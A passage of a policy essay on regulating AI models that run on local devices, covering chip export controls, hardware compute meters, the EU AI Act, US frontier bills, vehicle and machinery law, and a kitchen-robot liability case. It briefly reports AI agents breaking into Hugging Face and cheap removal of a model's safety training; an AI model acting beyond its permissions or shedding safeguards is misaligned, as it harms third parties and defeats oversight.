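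Controls may have a third effect, which neither side emphasises. They may hold back the training of Chinese models for longest, while Chinese services gradually move to hardware outside American control. DeepSeek's experience suggests that switching chips is easier for running a model than for training one. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek was still serving most of its output on Western chips, and that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of its next model. Later, in December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode.

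### Building oversight into the chip

Where export rules can't control how a chip is used after its sale, the chip itself could in principle report or limit that use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to oversee AI through hardware. Its ratings of five monitoring methods show how quickly the options become less practical.

| Method | How it works | Rating |
|---|---|---|
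| Cloud records | Providers use billing data on chips and hours | Currently deployable |
| Recognising training | Software looks for the typical power and network use of a training run | Currently deployable if customers cooperate |
| Customer identity checks | Providers find out who is renting large amounts of computing | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Inspectors look for large, steady electricity use | Currently deployable as a rough check |
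| Metering on the chip | The chip counts its own operations | Requires research and development |

Only the last could work on a device. Billing records don't cover machines that people own, and a laptop uses too little power to stand out. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. The laptop running Edge0's 145-billion-parameter model draws 120 watts, less than a thousandth as much.

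Ansari describes three designs for a meter. One spreads about 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, any of which can block the chip. With up to 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but an attacker could reach them physically. Another puts a separate supervising processor in a sealed case. This is easier to protect but might slow the chip, because all data would have to pass through the processor. The cheapest design uses performance counters that Nvidia's chips already contain. Ansari considers it the weakest, because engineers built the counters to find faults and software can access them.

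None of these exists as a working product. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become common enough. Ansari proposes only that the hardware reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because preventing a government from tampering with it is unrealistic.

A more basic problem is that a meter counts operations without showing what they are for. A model that uses 10 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations for each token, so a 5,000-token answer takes about 10¹⁴. A training run of 10²⁵ operations equals 100 billion such answers. Operation counts could therefore easily distinguish a training run from a single answer, but not a dangerous answer from a harmless one.

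### The case for licensed chips

Gomes proposes letting open weights circulate and putting safeguards in the hardware that runs them. Chips would use attestation, as some manufacturers already do for their own devices, to prove what they are running. Workloads without this proof would get only limited computing power. Gomes accepts that no single safeguard is enough, so software tests, legal liability and an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would support the system.

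The licence could work offline. In one design Ansari describes, the chip holds an allowance that shrinks with every calculation, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless it receives a newly signed one. A user could not extend the allowance by changing the device's clock, a trick that might work on a licence with a fixed expiry date. A farmer's tablet or a rescue robot could work without a connection until its allowance ran out, though its maker would have to set the allowance high enough for an emergency.

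Restricting models in one country pushes some users towards unsupervised suppliers, and the proposal addresses that problem. However, some of the evidence that this happens is weak. Gomes cites a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools, but employees ignoring workplace rules about chatbots is quite different from a country getting around a chip shortage.

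Gomes also cites researchers who, in 2024, removed a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. This creates a difficulty for the proposal, because a limit on unproven workloads low enough to prevent it would also block most ordinary use. The alternative is to allow only approved models to run. That would give whoever keeps the list power over every private computer, a much greater intrusion than Apple's abandoned photo scan. Gomes recognises that civil liberties need protection.

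### Chips already sold

Old chips would lack these features, and nobody could add a tamper-resistant meter to them. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the rules. The computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, and every new chip had a meter from a certain date, older chips' share of computing power would fall quickly.

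| Time since all new chips have meters | Share of computing power without one |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 percent |
| 2 years | 16 percent |
| 4 years | 2.6 percent |

This calculation assumes that no old chips wear out, so the real share would be lower. Within a few years, old hardware would no longer be a major problem for overseeing the largest training runs. But the share doesn't matter to someone running a single copy of a model, because a gaming card from 2025 will run the same open model just as well in 2031, and newer small models will probably make the card more useful.

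The plan also requires every major chipmaker to take part. A few companies now design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, which makes it easier for governments to impose a requirement. Ansari warns that this opportunity is disappearing about as fast as engineers could develop the meters. Buyers who dislike a metered Nvidia chip may choose a Huawei one, and more of them will do so if the meter is more intrusive.

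### A rule for the device itself

The United States has a different kind of rule for cars, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It bars the sale of connected passenger cars whose automated driving or communications software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a similar ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030. A Chinese-owned carmaker cannot sell such cars in the United States even if it builds them there.

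This rule covers software that can drive a car entirely without a person and equipment that connects a car to outside networks, regardless of the chip's speed. The concern is who can access a vehicle after it is sold, which Ruter also investigated in its Chinese electric bus. The 2025 rule does not cover buses, because it excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds.

Such a rule can work where chip thresholds fail, because a car is large, has a registered owner and needs approval to use public roads. Regulators can require manufacturers to declare each year where their software came from, and block sales by those that don't. Nobody has comparable control over what a person installs on a laptop.

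An exemption in the rule lets carmakers keep Chinese software that was finished before 17 March 2026, provided that no Chinese company maintains or changes it afterwards. This closes a possible route for interference, but it also bars the people who know the software best from fixing it, so the carmaker has to find someone else to repair a dangerous fault.

Open-source software is also exempt if its complete source code is available, but not if a company has adapted it for its own products without sharing the changes. This rule is hard to apply to open-weight models. A carmaker that downloaded a Chinese model, retrained it to drive and kept the new weights secret would probably lose the exemption. But an inspector would struggle to identify the model's origin from the finished car, since the new weights might look nothing like the originals.

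## What do laws assume about where a model runs?

Product laws put duties on whoever sells a car, robot or phone, whether its reasoning happens on board or on a server. A regulator therefore always has a company to hold responsible, even though a carmaker might be able to hide where its driving model came from. Laws written for AI put duties on whoever develops or provides a model, often only if training took more than a certain amount of computing. Few of these laws mention where the model runs, but most depend on a company still being able to change what it supplied. A company can do this with a hosted model or a robotaxi, but not with a model file on somebody's home computer.

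### Europe's duties for model providers

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has a chapter on *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The chapter applies whether the provider offers the model through an API, as a download or on a physical disk. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

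Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below that threshold, based on its abilities or number of users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk.

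Providers of open-source models don't have to supply the technical documentation if the weights are public and the licence lets people freely use, change and share the model. They still need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Providers of those models must report serious incidents, but they have no logs from other people's computers, so they have to learn of incidents there from victims, researchers or the press.

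Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Fable 5 shutdown showed that withdrawing a hosted model is practical, but the provider of an open-weight model could not recall copies already downloaded.

The Act also has to deal with people who change a model. According to guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A common approximation shows how high that bar is:

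*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Training a model with 27 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens takes about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold for taking on a provider's duties is a third of that, or 1.9 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens takes 1.6 × 10²⁰, about 12,000 times less. The rule spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes, but stripping a model's safety training also takes very little computation, so someone can do that and publish the result without taking on those duties.

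### The duty to mark AI content

Article 50 of the Act depends less on a model's size. It requires anyone who provides a system that generates text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect, with exceptions such as ordinary help with editing. The rule covers a drawing program on a laptop as well as a chatbot on a server.

Under Article 113 of the Act, this marking duty applies from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, provisionally agreed to give systems on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply.

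A provider can meet the duty for a downloaded program, but it can't make the mark permanent. If marking is a separate step after the model produces the image, an owner who controls the software can skip it. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties on users, including the duty to disclose a deepfake. The mark will therefore be most common on content from people with no reason to remove it.

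### Three American bills

The United States has no comparable federal law. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft statute by Ball would set national rules for developers and let states keep their authority over how people use and deploy AI.

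By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act has changed since its first version in July.

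| Bill | Before the weights leave the developer | After people have downloaded them |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The government can block a dangerous model, and independent organisations evaluate it | An order could stop the developer from distributing more copies |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs approval to release the model | Approval comes too late to affect existing copies |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model, and the Commerce Secretary can block its release | A halting order has the same limit, but the developer may have to pay for harm |

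The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change big enough to require an assessment of catastrophic risk. The assessment could stop a dangerous release, but the duties in that text fall on developers, not on people who download the weights. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, reported that the July version would also allow a model's development or deployment to be suspended. If the weights are already public, a suspension can prevent the next version but not the use of the current one. An earlier Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, counted an open-source release as deployment.

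MONITOR focuses almost entirely on the decision to release a model. That suits open-weight models, because the regulator cannot reverse a release, but evaluators have to anticipate what people will be able to do with the model after months of fine-tuning.

The SAFE AI Act probably reaches furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This liability can apply even when the model runs on a private computer, because it requires only a victim, a court and a developer with money. It would work less well against a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States. If somebody retrained a copy of a model for hacking, courts would also have to decide whether its attacks were still unintended actions of the developer's model.

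The draft also includes an emergency power, which *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. That power would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap holds, anyone could download a model as good as today's best closed one more than a year before most of the measures took effect.

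### Why training computation is a poor guide to small models

The July FRONTIER text sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Epoch AI's estimates put OpenAI's GPT-5 between the two thresholds and DeepSeek-R1 below both.

Models small enough to run on a device almost never reach these thresholds. By the formula above, a model with 27 billion parameters would have to train on 62 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations. A phone model with 3 billion parameters would need about 560 trillion tokens.

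A training-compute threshold can miss capable small models, because distillation can make them much stronger with little extra computation. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. DeepSeek reported that the resulting model scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, against 63.6 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. If each example had 5,000 tokens and the model was trained on it twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a six-thousandth of the European threshold. That figure excludes the computation used to train R1, which accounts for much of the smaller model's new ability.

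A developer can also use more computing when the model answers. Ansari writes that a skill that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately may take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or tries many times. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a program in 5 percent of its attempts. If it makes 100 attempts and can test each one, its chance of finding a working attack is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. These attempts don't add to its training total. Ansari found that neither the European threshold nor the American reporting rule of 2023, which is no longer in force, accounted for the computing a model uses when it answers.

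A big advantage of thresholds is that a developer can calculate the number before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Ansari therefore keeps them as a first filter. The European threshold is less rigid than it looks because the Commission can add a model that falls below it, though someone first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

The FRONTIER text lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. Allowing increases makes sense because computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually catches companies far from the frontier. Ball makes that objection to thresholds in general, and adds that many of those designed before reasoning models appeared would have missed such models. But a regulator that can only raise the threshold can't lower it to cover a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

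Ball would regulate companies instead of models, which would cover everything a large developer makes, including the small model it ships on a phone. The July bill already does this in part, since some of its duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up that distilled a frontier model for a few million dollars would escape those duties too. Regulating companies works best while dangerous abilities are expensive to produce, but distillation makes those abilities cheap to copy.

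### How vehicle law follows the car

Vehicle law applies regardless of the model's size. In the EU, an authority must approve a type of car before the maker can sell it, and UN Regulation 156 covers later changes to its software. The maker needs an audited process for managing updates and a record of which software each approved type runs. Before sending an update, the maker must check whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority must first extend the approval.

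The United States does not require government approval for ordinary cars. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and the main control comes afterwards. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair it for free. Under this rule, Waymo's software fixes for how its cars drive around school buses and construction zones became recalls.

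Where the reasoning runs hardly matters under either system. If a car brakes late because it waited for a server, the car is unsafe and its maker has to fix it. China's mandatory driving standard also puts its duties on the manufacturer.

A UN regulation on automated driving would extend this approach to cars that need no driver. A UN working party approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. New UN regulations usually take at least six months after adoption to come into force, so this one is unlikely to do so before early 2027. The draft would require makers to show that they manage safety throughout the company, present a structured argument that the system is safe, pass tests and keep reporting on how their vehicles perform. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, where makers certify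 their own cars. The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, although they limited each type to small numbers.

Vehicle law is weaker when the driving software doesn't come with the car. In 2016 the American start-up comma.ai planned to sell a device that would steer and brake certain existing cars on motorways. NHTSA sent it questions about safety and threatened daily fines if it did not answer. The company cancelled the device and a month later published its software, openpilot, for anyone to download. Drivers have since installed it in their own cars. American law bars makers, dealers and repair shops from knowingly disabling a car's required safety equipment, but the ban doesn't cover private owners.

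Unlike a robot in a kitchen, cars are subject to other checks that make up for some of this. They carry number plates, many countries inspect them regularly, and in Germany a car loses its operating permit if somebody changes it in a way likely to endanger others.

### What robot makers owe in the EU

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess and reduce a machine's risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, before selling it. An independent body must check any machine-learning system that performs a safety function, such as stopping the machine's arm near a person, if the system's behaviour can keep changing. The machine must also record interventions in its software and new versions of its safety software, and keep those records for five years after each upload.

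AI in such machines could also have fallen under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. In May 2026, the Parliament and the Council agreed to regulate it mainly through machinery law, to avoid overlapping requirements. They also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI built into other regulated products until August 2028.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of almost any product that connects to another device or a network, though not cars, which have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From 11 December 2027, when the other duties start, manufacturers will also have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people normally use the product for less time.

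This law directly addresses reasoning that is split between a device and a server. If a robot needs a remote service to perform one of its functions, and its maker designed that service or had it built, the service counts as part of the product. A robot maker therefore can't avoid the security rules by moving its planner to a data centre. If the maker rents access to somebody else's general-purpose model, it is less clear how much of that model counts as part of the product.

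### A household robot with a downloaded model

Suppose a company sells a two-armed kitchen robot in the EU in September 2028, when all these rules should apply. The owner replaces its planning model with a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model that a hobbyist has fine-tuned for cooking. The robot then tips a pan of boiling water over a visitor. Assume the robot counts as machinery and not as a household appliance, which would fall under separate EU safety rules.

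| Duty | The robot as sold | After the owner changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The robot's maker | Nobody clearly has to test the new combination |
| Logging | The maker has to build in a record of certain software changes | Nobody clearly has to record the new model's decisions |
| Correction | The maker | The maker for its own software, and nobody for the downloaded copy |
| Compensation | The maker, if the robot was defective | It depends on what caused the accident |

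The maker tested the robot with its own model. The original developer of the open model may owe only a copyright policy and a summary of training data, because the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Neither duty covers the handling of boiling water. The hobbyist used far too little computing to become the model's provider. The owner would normally take on the manufacturer's duties by substantially modifying the machine, but the Machinery Regulation exempts non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use. The AI Act also exempts private users from the duties of businesses that use AI, though it is less clear whether somebody who rebuilds a system at home could count as its provider.

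The maker's legal position depends partly on how it designed and advertised the robot. If it advertises that owners can install other models, it has to treat that as part of the robot's intended use and assess the risk. If it locked the software and the owner broke the lock, the maker has a much better defence. In either case, it can keep the limits on force and speed in a separate controller that the planning model can't change. Those limits would still work after the owner swaps the model, but they wouldn't prevent every accident, because a slow, gentle arm can still tip a pan.

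The robot's record may help show that somebody changed the software, but it is much less likely to show why the new model moved the pan, because the required record covers interventions and safety software. If the owner had connected the robot to a hosted model instead, the provider might have logs of the instructions it sent and could correct the fault for other customers. That would not make the provider responsible for the robot's physical safety.

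The visitor can seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and requires proof that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. The maker would probably be liable if the robot lacked a safety limit that people could reasonably expect. The maker could defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when sold and that the owner's change, which was outside the maker's control, caused the accident.

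A claim against the model's developer would be harder. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would probably protect the hobbyist. That exclusion might not cover a company that published the original model to attract customers, but the visitor would still have to show that a general-purpose model was defective because it handled a pan badly after someone else had retrained it.

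That leaves the owner, whom the visitor could sue for negligence under national law. The visitor would have to prove that installing the model was careless and that doing so caused the burn, and would have little evidence from inside the model. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, partly by giving victims access to evidence, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about renewed calls for liability rules and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system.

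Ball tentatively concludes that existing law suits self-driving cars and robots reasonably well. That seems right for a robot that still runs its maker's software. One could also defend the result after the swap, since people who modify their own power tools generally bear the risk. But the visitor did not choose the model and may receive nothing if the owner has neither savings nor insurance that covers a modified robot.
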